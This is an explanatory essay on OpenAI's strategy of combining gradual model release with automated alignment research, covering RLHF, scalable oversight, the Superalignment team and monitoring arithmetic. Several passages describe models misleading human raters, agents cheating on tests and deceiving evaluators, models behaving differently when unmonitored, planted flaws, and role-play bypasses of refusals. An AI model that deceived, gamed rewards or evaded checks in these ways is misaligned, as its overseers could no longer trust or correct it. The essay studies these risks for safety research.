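# OpenAI's plan to combine public release of models with automated alignment research

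## Background: supervising AI models before and after release

Since 2022, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has described two ways of making advanced AI systems safe. One is iterative deployment, in which the company releases a series of gradually stronger models and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. The other is to build an AI system that can do safety research about as well as a human expert. It is unclear whether a company can learn from released models how to align systems that no human can supervise, and whether AI can do the remaining safety research.

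Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend and to act on acceptable values. In ordinary software, a programmer writes out every step, so a wrong result comes from a wrong instruction. Kahn (2022) explained in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* that with AI, people set the goal but the software learns its own way of reaching it, often by a logic that its makers cannot follow. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave Kahn an example. When a user asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might answer with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in text from the internet, where one such request could plausibly be followed by others.

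Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. Superintelligence is, in OpenAI's short definition, "AI vastly smarter than humans". It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a single system that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a person.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

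In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the default model for its customers. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the full training method.

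The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers themselves. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. The model then produced between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so a modest amount of human work produces a lot of data.

From those pairs, covering 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a second model, the reward model. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Training minimises

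$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $K$ is the number of answers in the ranking, $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores amount to a prediction that a contractor is as likely to pick one answer as the other. A gap of 2 amounts to a prediction of about 88% for the higher-scoring answer. The reward model is therefore a forecast of what the contractors would like.

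In the last step, the language model answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human rates the answers at this stage. A model trained too hard to raise its score will start to exploit the reward model's errors, so the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the version that had imitated the contractors. They could also collect new rankings of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

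Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the rate of made-up facts was 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's pretraining, the initial phase of next-word prediction. InstructGPT also took about 20,000 hours of human feedback, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022).

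Some of these results are less impressive than they sound because Ouyang and colleagues measured success mainly by asking the people whose preferences had shaped the training which outputs they preferred. A separate group of contractors who had produced no training data gave similar verdicts, but contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also found no significant improvement on tests of bias. They thought the models' greatest limitation might be that the models usually followed the user's instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

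### When the raters cannot judge the answer

A reward model can only be as good as the human rankings it is trained on. OpenAI wrote in August 2022 that RLHF has a "fundamental limitation" because it assumes that humans can accurately evaluate what the AI system does. Some tasks, such as finding all the flaws in a large codebase or a scientific paper, are much harder to evaluate than others.

A rater who has an afternoon to judge the codebase can run the program, read a few files and see whether the code looks tidy. A flaw in a file that the rater never opened does not lower the ranking. The reward model then learns to give the same score to sound code and to code that merely looks sound, and the last step of RLHF pushes the language model towards whichever is easier to produce. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper, describes a more extreme case, in which a superhuman model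 writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human raters would not be able to tell reliably whether the code did what the user wanted, whether the model answered questions about it honestly, or whether the code was safe to run.

Experimental evidence suggests that something like this already happens with weak models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), ten student programmers judged programs that a model wrote before and after RLHF. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests on it. After RLHF, the share of programs they approved rose by 14 percentage points, while correctness barely rose. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before RLHF and 47.9% after. They spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests,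 so reduced effort doesn't explain the change. But the programs had become harder to read, and the wrong ones now tended to pass the simple tests that a hurried person writes.

I don't think this weakness is just a result of how the researchers rewarded programming. A program earned that reward by passing the two simplest tests available, without any model of human ratings. But a parallel experiment on questions about long passages used a reward model trained on votes from a popular public site for comparing chatbots, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the fault seems to lie in the reward and not in reinforcement learning as such. However, the models were small and the time limits were tight.

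The proposed remedy is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help humans judge work that they could not judge well alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines the aim as supervision that stays reliable even after models reach broadly human-level performance. One proposed method is debate, in which a model argues both sides of a question and a human judge decides. Another is recursive reward modelling, in which people train an assistant with human feedback, use its criticisms to supervise a stronger model, and repeat the process.

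Such methods are hard to test because the systems they are meant for do not exist yet. Bowman and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, used exam questions and timed reading questions on which a chatbot knew more than the participants but still made frequent mistakes. People who could question the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than it did alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without help. The trial was small, with five people per task, and the researchers excluded one person from each group for doing too well unaided. OpenAI had a similar early result: raters found 50% more flaws in summaries when a model supplied critical comments, even when people had deliberately written the summaries to be plausible but wrong. It also warned that an assistant's own subtle biases could be amplified. A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023),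 which announced a new team for the problem, stated that existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

### What OpenAI could observe from GPT-2 and GPT-3

Releasing a model gives its developer a source of information beyond supervision during training. OpenAI had tried two quite different forms of release before InstructGPT.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company withheld the full model because people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. In May OpenAI released a medium version and adopted the term "staged release" for releasing a family of models gradually, with time after each stage to assess the effects.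 It released a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November.

Much of what OpenAI learned in those nine months came from research partners. In August, OpenAI reported that researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. By November, the Cornell researchers had credibility scores out of 10 for three sizes of the model: 6.07 for the medium version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. The small difference between the two highest scores made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which was not enough to rely on the detector alone.

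OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse, but this is weak evidence of safety because anyone who downloads a model can run it on their own machine, out of the developer's sight. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The partners' studies needed access to the model but not a public release. Holding the model back also did not keep the technology scarce, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. MIT Technology Review reported that researchers disagreed at the time over whether withholding the model was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt. The argument over what the episode showed resumed in 2025.

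OpenAI began offering GPT-3 in June 2020 but kept the model on its own servers. Customers sent text through an application programming interface (API) and got text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, smaller businesses could use a model too expensive for them to run, and the company could respond to misuse. OpenAI started with a private beta, reviewed each application built on the model before it launched, and could cut off a customer at any time.

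This arrangement let the company see far more of how its models were used. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of answers because past influence operations relied on long misleading articles, but a pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules. These are the company's own accounts, and they give few figures more precise than "hundreds". Still, OpenAI had control over the use of GPT-3 that it lacked with GPT-2. OpenAI (2024) later described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers' use of its newer models, which it could not have done if the hackers had been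 running the models on their own hardware.

OpenAI also found that existing benchmarks often missed the risks it saw in practice. That problem has since grown. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

OpenAI also used its API for alignment work. Most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT were ones that customers had typed into an earlier version of the model. Some customers noticed that the new model's answers were less creative, which OpenAI had not realised from public benchmarks. But people could recognise such problems when they saw them. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that aligning the models on its API was much easier than aligning AGI, because most customers' tasks were not very hard for humans to supervise and the models were not smarter than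 humans.

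## 2022 to July 2023: from an alignment plan to the Superalignment team

In March 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, published a short essay about AI systems that humans would be unable to supervise. He doubted that people had to work out how to align such systems by themselves. They could instead, he argued, build an AI system just good enough to speed up alignment research and let it help with the rest. In July 2023 OpenAI gave this task to a new team, called Superalignment, with a deadline of four years.

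### Leike's minimal viable product

In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is already useful to someone. Leike's version for alignment was an AI system aligned well enough to be trusted with research on aligning its more capable successors. He reasoned that humans can currently solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Finding a permanent solution to alignment may not be one of them. Researchers who insist on finding it themselves may be attempting something they can't yet do, whereas a system that does useful research could help them find it later, if it exists.

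Leike didn't think such a system had to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. He found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one, and he wondered what the best of 100 or a million ideas from a future language model would look like. Spending five minutes on each of a million ideas would take a person about 40 working years, so a model would also have to do most of the sorting at that scale.

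At the time, alignment researchers had more ideas than people to pursue them. Automating the research would let an organisation make progress on alignment by spending money on compute. The automated system would not have to be fully aligned. It could work without access to the open internet, and its output could leave out some of the information it had, as long as that output was sometimes helpful.

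One objection to the plan is that people may be unable to recognise good alignment research. Leike replied that they would then be unable to judge human researchers' proposals either, so the field would be stuck with or without automation. His reply seems right for honest mistakes, but a misaligned system is more likely than a human colleague to have planted a flaw on purpose.

Leike saw a serious drawback. Experimental alignment researchers spend most of their time on the same work as ordinary machine learning researchers, so a system that speeds up alignment might speed up AI progress even more. He expected machine learning research to become automated anyway, in which case his project would not change the overall pace. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, called this response confusing.

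### August 2022: three pillars and five limitations

In August 2022, Leike and his colleagues John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu made the idea part of the company's official approach. OpenAI wrote that its alignment research had three pillars: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help humans evaluate AI, and training them to do alignment research.

Human feedback meant RLHF, which OpenAI was already using on InstructGPT. Help with evaluation meant scalable oversight. For example, OpenAI had trained a model to summarise whole books. A rater who had not read the book would need a long time to check such a summary, so the model also wrote chapter summaries for the rater to compare with the full summary. Another model answered questions by browsing the web and gave quotes and links that a rater could follow.

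The third pillar was Leike's minimal viable product, a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than humans can. OpenAI aimed for this because it knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and it thought finding one was probably very difficult. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing the system's work, until they could hand over "almost all of the cognitive labor".

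OpenAI thought language models suited this job because they had absorbed a lot about human values from the internet and researchers could give them many alignment tasks as text or code. The system would need human-level skill only in the relevant fields, so OpenAI expected it to be easier to align than a general-purpose system. None of OpenAI's models was good enough yet, including Codex, which wrote code, and WebGPT, which searched the web.

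OpenAI also reasoned that language models do not pursue goals of their own "out of the box". This argument is weaker now, because it applied to models that had only learned to predict text, and developers have since used far more reinforcement learning to turn language models into agents. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, recalled in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that several early agents cheated on programming tests or often deceived people in evaluations. He also reported that later models were much better aligned, and that fairly simple changes to their training had been enough to achieve this.

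The plan depends on OpenAI's belief that judging alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. Leike defended this belief in two podcast interviews in 2023, with Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* and with Rob Wiblin of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He told Filan that picking a good smartphone is easier than making one, and that reviewing a paper takes much less effort than doing the research. Computer science also has many problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

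The puzzles are the weakest of these comparisons because a computer can check a proposed solution with certainty, and no such check exists for a paper about how to align a future model. Peer review is a closer match, but Leike pointed out to Wiblin that some researchers have got away with fake results for decades. In the post that set out the three pillars, OpenAI gave finding all the flaws in a scientific paper as an example of a task that is hard for humans to evaluate. These positions are compatible, since judging research can be easier than producing it and still be too hard to do reliably. But they make the third pillar depend on the second, because people can only hand over research if AI helps them check it.

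OpenAI ended with its own list of limitations. Besides the risk that AI assistants would amplify biases, it named four:

- It was investing too little in robustness, which means making a model behave well even on unusual or hostile inputs, and in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.
- If AI development took a sharp turn, most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful.
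- The hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with giving a model the right training signal.
- The least capable models that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if they were not properly aligned.

OpenAI conceded that it "won't get much help from our own systems" if the last point is true. The plan would then lose its main advantage, which is that the first automated researcher should be much easier to align than a superintelligence. Underinvestment in robustness and interpretability was the easiest listed limitation to fix, and both were on the new team's agenda a year later.

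### ChatGPT and "Planning for AGI and beyond"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and called it the latest step in its iterative deployment of AI systems (OpenAI, 2022). The company wrote that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex had shaped the safeguards. It made ChatGPT free to use because it wanted feedback on problems it did not yet know about. People who reported problems could enter a contest to win up to $500 in API credits.

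OpenAI already knew that its training method caused some flaws. ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because the human trainers preferred long answers that looked more thorough. It also sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded plausible, and OpenAI noted that its reinforcement learning had no source of truth to correct them.

OpenAI's staff did not foresee how many people would use ChatGPT. According to an account that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Others bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The company's president tweeted that it had reached a million users within five days.

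This success changed how OpenAI organised alignment research. Leike told Filan that his alignment team had two groups. One worked on aligning the company's most capable models, above all GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The other worked on alignment problems that did not exist yet. After ChatGPT became a big product, many teams, with probably more than a hundred people in total, worked on improving its RLHF. The group that worked on future problems became the core of Superalignment.

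In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the company's approach to AGI in "Planning for AGI and beyond", which put iterative deployment first. Altman argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and pass regulation. He also wanted to avoid situations in which humanity has only one chance to get something right.

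Altman then restated two of the three pillars as a sequence. AI would help humans evaluate the outputs of more complex models and monitor complex systems in the shorter term, and help come up with new alignment techniques in the longer term. He said little about how releasing models would contribute to the later stage.

Altman said OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if deployment did more harm than good, such as by empowering malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. He thought that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, but that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase. He favoured independent audits before the release of new systems. He warned that an AGI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that developers might have to coordinate to slow down at critical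 moments. Altman gave no threshold for any of this and no way to measure the ratio, so an outsider could not have established whether OpenAI was keeping to these conditions.

### July 2023: a team with a deadline

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and its chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by the time of the announcement. The team's intermediate goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher".

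OpenAI thought that superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade. It explained in a footnote that it referred to superintelligence rather than AGI because it was very unsure how fast the technology would develop and so chose the harder target. Leike told Filan that the task was to align one AI system with one set of human values. He left to others the questions of which values to choose and how to prevent people from misusing an aligned system.

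In another footnote, OpenAI said that to succeed, the team would also have to persuade the wider community of machine learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that its solution worked. One reason, Leike told Filan, was that people find it easy to convince themselves of things they have an incentive to believe. The standard was still loose, because OpenAI did not say who would speak for the community or how many of its members had to agree, and Leike acknowledged that experts disagreed even about which research directions were most promising. If the team failed to reach a very high level of confidence, OpenAI hoped its findings would at least help others to plan.

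Leike told Wiblin that the team chose four years because nobody knew how much time there would be, and it wanted an ambitious deadline that it could still meet. He explained the intermediate goals to Filan by working backwards from that deadline. By mid-2025, the team should have a set of techniques that it would trust to align an automated researcher, with mostly engineering left to do. By mid-2026, the automated researcher should be mostly finished, leaving a year to use it on superintelligence.

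This schedule depended on other people's work, because the team was not trying to make models smarter. Leike expected someone to build models capable of machine learning research even if OpenAI did not, and he wanted to be ready to trust them with alignment research when they arrived. His team had already tried GPT-4 as a research assistant and found it "just not very useful". If models improved slowly, the team would miss its deadline, but Leike thought this would do no harm because superintelligence would also be further away. If the models were ready but the alignment methods were not, OpenAI would have to tell the public that it had failed.

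The team had about 20 people, and Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of 2023 and probably never more than 100. He put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. A play-money prediction market gave the team a 15% chance of succeeding within four years, but Leike's estimate had no deadline, so the two figures are closer than they look. Much of his optimism came from how well RLHF had worked on language models. He did not believe RLHF would work on superintelligence, so its success is evidence mainly about the early part of the plan, up to a system of roughly human ability.

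### How the team meant to align an automated researcher

OpenAI divided the work on the automated researcher into three steps: develop a training method that scales, validate the resulting model, and stress-test the whole process.

The training step combined scalable oversight with research on how models generalise. In the simplest form of oversight, one model writes a program and a second model writes a critique of it. A human can usually confirm a bug described in the critique, even one they would never have found themselves. As in recursive reward modelling, the human and the critic can then supervise the training of a better critic.

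To test whether this works, researchers need a method that does not rely on experts knowing all the right answers. Leike told Filan that researchers could insert a subtle flaw into a piece of work and show people either the original or the flawed version at random. Since the researchers know which version is flawed, they can measure how often people notice with and without AI help.

Another test compares the flaws a model can detect with the flaws it reports. Researchers train one copy of a model to tell flawed programs from sound ones, and prompt another copy to describe any flaws it finds. Suppose the detector picks out 90 of 100 flawed programs, but the critic points out the flaw in only 60. The model has information about some 30 flaws that is not reaching the human. Leike called this difference the discriminator-critique gap. A small gap would be somewhat reassuring even about sabotage,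 because a model able to plant a hidden bug should also be able to detect it, and a copy of that model would report it. This assumes that training the detector brings out all the information the model has about the flaws, which Leike thought there was good reason to believe.

Filan worried that, over time, the critic might learn to write criticism that only sounds good and the humans might learn to look for more of it. Leike agreed that whether this would happen was one of the key things to find out.

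Even with good critics, people will check only part of what a model does. A programmer model that loses reward for every bug its raters catch might learn to avoid all bugs or only those that humans find, and the same feedback fits both. Research on generalisation was meant to predict which lesson a model would learn and to steer it towards the right one.

InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in German, although its extra training had been almost entirely in English. ChatGPT learned to refuse help with crimes, but users found that it would still help if they asked it to play a role. Leike did not know why the first behavior had carried over to new situations and the second had not. To study this, the team sorted the questions in existing datasets into easy ones, which a small model answered correctly, and hard ones. It then looked for ways to raise a large model's accuracy on all the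 questions while giving it answers only to the easy ones.

The team would next have to validate the trained model by checking whether it was aligned or only appeared to be. OpenAI planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model.

OpenAI researchers had already made a first attempt at searching a model's internals. They showed GPT-4 pieces of text and a record of how strongly a single neuron in the older GPT-2 had responded to each word, and had it write an explanation of what the neuron did. They then scored the explanation by having GPT-4 use it alone to predict the neuron's responses to new text. They did this for all of GPT-2's roughly 300,000 neurons, including one that responded to text about Canada. Leike told Wiblin that most of the explanations were not very good, partly because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. But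 since both the writing and the scoring were automatic, researchers could work on improving the method by using more compute.

Leike insisted on keeping training and validation apart. If a tool finds signs of deception in a model, developers might be tempted to train the model until the signs disappear. The model could then learn to deceive in ways the tool misses, which would make the tool useless. He suggested to Filan that the team could train one model with scalable oversight and another with generalisation methods, and have each check the other's answers.

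Finally, the team would stress-test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected them. It did not aim to repair these models. To keep the exercise safe, the researchers would give the model a pointless secret goal, such as, whenever it predicts that nobody is monitoring it, running a Python command that does nothing. Leike compared this to hiring someone to test a building's security by breaking in and shaking your hand.

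He also hoped to learn how hard it is to produce a model that lies consistently. If researchers have to help a model a lot before it can fool their checks, a model is less likely to develop that ability by accident. The test is more informative when the methods fail than when they succeed, because the methods might catch every model the researchers thought to build and still miss a kind of deception nobody had imagined. OpenAI acknowledged that future models might be able to detect and undermine supervision during their own training.

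### Which research tasks AI would take over

Leike expected AI to take over one type of task after another from everyone on his team, rather than replace its members one by one. The humans would concentrate on what was left. He told Filan that the tasks fell into two groups.

One group is ordinary machine learning engineering: writing the code for an experiment, running it and looking at the results. The other is questions specific to alignment, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight, how to make progress in interpretability, or what to do next after finishing a paper. Leike expected the AI field in general to automate the engineering, but his team would have to work out how to automate work on the alignment questions. He thought help with these would be especially valuable because researchers were still so confused about the basics.

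Leike proposed automating a research programme by giving a model small, separate tasks and combining the results. This was meant to avoid needing a system that pursues long-term goals, which could make it more dangerous. One task might be to read a new paper and suggest next experiments, and another to write the code for one of them. In training, a human would judge straight away whether a suggestion looked good, without waiting years to see if the project succeeded. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment well requires a view of the whole problem. Leike thought that describing the broader goal in the model's instructions would be enough.

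Leike was willing to accept that a model trained this way might be less capable than one that learned directly from the final outcomes of research. Customers may abandon a safer chatbot if its competitors are more capable, but an automated researcher only has to be useful to the company that built it.

So far, AI has taken over these tasks in roughly the order Leike expected. In *Alignment is not solved* he reported that by January 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, running standard procedures mostly by itself, and doing most of the reading of records of model behaviour. Research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, was proving harder. Anthropic had spent much of 2025 working on supervising tasks that have no clear right answer and had made little progress. Leike was not very troubled by this, because his team spent only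 a very small fraction of its research time on decisions of taste.

### How much faster research could go

Even a small share of tasks left to humans can limit how fast research goes. Leike told Filan that he wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because that would multiply research output by 100 or 1,000.

To see where these numbers come from, take a research project that needs 1,000 hours of human work. If AI takes over a share $a$ of it and works $s$ times as fast as the humans did, research speeds up by a factor of

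$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + \frac{a}{s}}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much faster a computer program runs when they speed up one part of it. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives the example of an AI tool that does 20% of a job 20 times as fast, which makes the whole job only 1.235 times as fast. If the AI is so fast that only the human work takes noticeable time, $a/s$ shrinks to zero and the speed-up reaches its limit of $1/(1-a)$.

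| Share of work automated | Human hours left per project | Maximum increase in output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100 | 10 times |
| 99% | 10 | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 times |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last tenth of the work. Automating the first 90% raises output by a factor of 10 at most, and automating another 9.9% raises it by a further factor of 100.

The human share also has to include time spent checking the AI's work. Suppose AI does 99% of the original work, leaving ten hours for humans, but reviewing the AI's output takes them another 40. Each project then takes 50 human hours, and the maximum gain falls from 100 times to 20. OpenAI expected its researchers to move from producing research to reviewing it, so the gain depends heavily on how much easier it is to review research than to produce it.

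Anthropic estimated that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). If humans did the remaining 74% at their old speed, output could rise to at most 1.35 times its earlier level. The actual increase could well be larger, because AI also helps people with the work they still do. The estimate covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, of which alignment is only a part.

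The limit of $1/(1-a)$ assumes that a project needs every type of task in a fixed proportion. In practice, researchers can sometimes make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another, for instance by running many extra experiments when nobody has time to pick the best ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derived a more general limit,

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-a}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

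where $\sigma$ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. At $\sigma = 0$ this is the simple formula. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, automating 90% of the work could raise output by a factor of up to about 370 instead of 10.

But to get near that limit, a company would need an enormous amount of AI labour. In Tadepalli's model, total output cannot exceed the combined labour of the humans and the AI. A team of 30 people that wants 100 times its former output therefore needs AI systems that do the work of at least 2,970 more researchers. Leike spoke of "millions of virtual people", which is why he thought the team would need so much compute. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute used by experiments, which could also be a bottleneck.

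### From one model generation to the next

The team had to work out how to align the next model, which Leike called GPT-N+1. It did not plan to ask its first automated researcher how to align a superintelligence. Leike told Wiblin that he had no idea how to do that, that he didn't think anyone else did, and that people alive today might never find out.

Human researchers would first align a model about as capable as they are and test it until they trusted it to do research. They would then run many copies of it to work out how to align a somewhat more capable model. Once the humans and their AI assistants were confident that the new model was aligned too, it would take over the research and work on its successor. By repeating these steps, the researchers would eventually reach superintelligence. Leike argued that if humans can align the next model, an aligned AI system as smart as those humans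 should be able to do it as well.

Leike told Filan that an actual solution for superintelligence would probably look quite different from anything in use in 2023. It might include formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a certain property) or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees. The early automated researchers would only need to improve on current techniques enough for the next generation to take over.

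But every handover has to succeed. If there were ten, each with an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten would succeed is about 60%. The risks are unlikely to be independent, since a model with a hidden flaw would also help judge its successor. Leike's condition was that researchers must be confident at each step that the new model is aligned enough to do alignment research.

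They might not have long to become confident. Leike thought it reasonably likely that AI would at some point improve very quickly, and told Filan that automated researchers might then have to do thousands of years' worth of work every week. Doing even one thousand years of work in a week would take about 52,000 people working full time. But he expected some delay between generations, because training a large new model usually takes a few months. During that time, the current automated researcher could keep working on how to align the new model.

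## How public release and automated research were meant to fit together

None of OpenAI's or Leike's main texts on the plan, from August 2022 to July 2023, gives a full explanation of how releasing models would help to produce an automated alignment researcher. Parts of the explanation appear in the company's alignment plan, Altman's post on AGI, the Superalignment announcement, and Leike's essays and interviews. Together they make a fairly coherent argument, although one step, about money, is mostly inference.

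### From customers to an automated researcher

OpenAI wrote in August 2022 that its API gave its alignment researchers a "rich feedback loop", because customers brought a very diverse set of tasks that they were willing to pay for. From this feedback, the company learned that some customers found InstructGPT less creative, which public benchmarks had not shown. The likely cause is a flaw that Leike later described to Filan: RLHF pushes a model towards the answers that raters like best and does nothing to preserve variety. When people asked InstructGPT for a joke, it kept telling the same five or so. A customer who asked for twenty jokes would notice the repetition, which a benchmark that grades a single joke would miss.

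OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be enough to align AGI, but it called the method a core building block of its preferred scalable oversight proposals and therefore worth perfecting. In recursive reward modelling, for example, a flaw that RLHF introduces in the first assistant can spread to every later round. Customers who complain about a chatbot therefore help fix part of the future system. OpenAI also thought it could probably build sufficiently aligned research assistants without fundamentally new ideas.

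Learning from public release only helps if lessons from one model still apply to the next. OpenAI expected the transition from current systems to AGI to be "somewhat continuous", and releasing models in small steps was supposed to take advantage of that. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, most of what people learned should still apply, and they should be able to recover from new mistakes. Altman wrote for OpenAI in February 2023 that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it very difficult to plan without trying things out.

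OpenAI also planned to build its research assistants from its products, and named future versions of WebGPT, InstructGPT and Codex as a possible foundation. In his December 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike suggested that OpenAI could train these assistants much as it had trained InstructGPT. Alignment researchers would do the job that contractors had done for InstructGPT, and their preferences would show whether a new version was more useful to them. OpenAI planned to give alignment researchers outside the company access to the first model that could help.

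The research was also supposed to be used in OpenAI's products. Leike told Filan that his team needed some way to tell whether its work on future problems was useful, and that GPT-5, which did not exist yet, could provide one. He said that if the team was doing its job well, its techniques should help align that model. In the Superalignment announcement, OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, including by scaling up and deploying new methods.

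Altman also hoped that gradual release would give people time to work out collectively what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". Neither he nor Leike tied this to automated research, but the two are connected because Leike's team left open which values a superintelligence should have and who should choose them. Automated researchers might solve the technical problem in weeks, but a society could easily take years to agree on the values.

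The role of money in the plan is harder to document. OpenAI said in 2020 that income from its API would help pay for its research. Leike told Filan that RLHF had made models much more commercially valuable, which made it more attractive for companies to invest in the kind of research that had produced it. Neither said in these texts that ChatGPT sales would pay for automated alignment research. But the team's main bet was that it could turn compute into alignment research, and a great deal of compute requires a great deal of income or investment. It is fairly safe to infer that OpenAI expected its products to bring in some of that money.

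### What public use could not test

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from customers' tasks to the tasks that Superalignment existed for. OpenAI acknowledged that most of what customers asked for was easy for humans to supervise. Leike told Wiblin that his team had to distinguish a system that truly wants to help from one that only pretends to while people are looking. The two behave identically under observation. He also said that GPT-4 was generally not smart enough to hide malicious code where its users would not find it. If millions of people use GPT-4 and none finds such code, we learn very little about a model that could hide it.

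Leike did have a proposal for models already in use. He wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that developers should go on supervising their systems after deployment, so that a highly capable system always faces some chance that someone will check what it does. To see how far this gets, suppose people check a random share $p$ of a model's actions and recognise a harmful action with probability $d$ when they check it. If the model takes $k$ harmful actions, the chance that people catch at least one is

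$$1-(1-pd)^k$$

Suppose reviewers check 1% of actions and the model takes 100 harmful ones. If they recognise every harmful action they look at, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one. If they recognise one in ten, the chance falls to under 10%. If they can't recognise any, the chance is zero, however many people use the model.

Public release can help with $k$, since a flaw that shows up once in a million conversations will show up often in a billion. It does much less for $d$, which scalable oversight is meant to raise. This is probably the best argument for pursuing both parts of the plan together, because each supplies something the other lacks. But large numbers don't help if a single harmful action does the damage, because at $k=1$, people who check 1% of actions will miss the harmful one at least 99% of the time.

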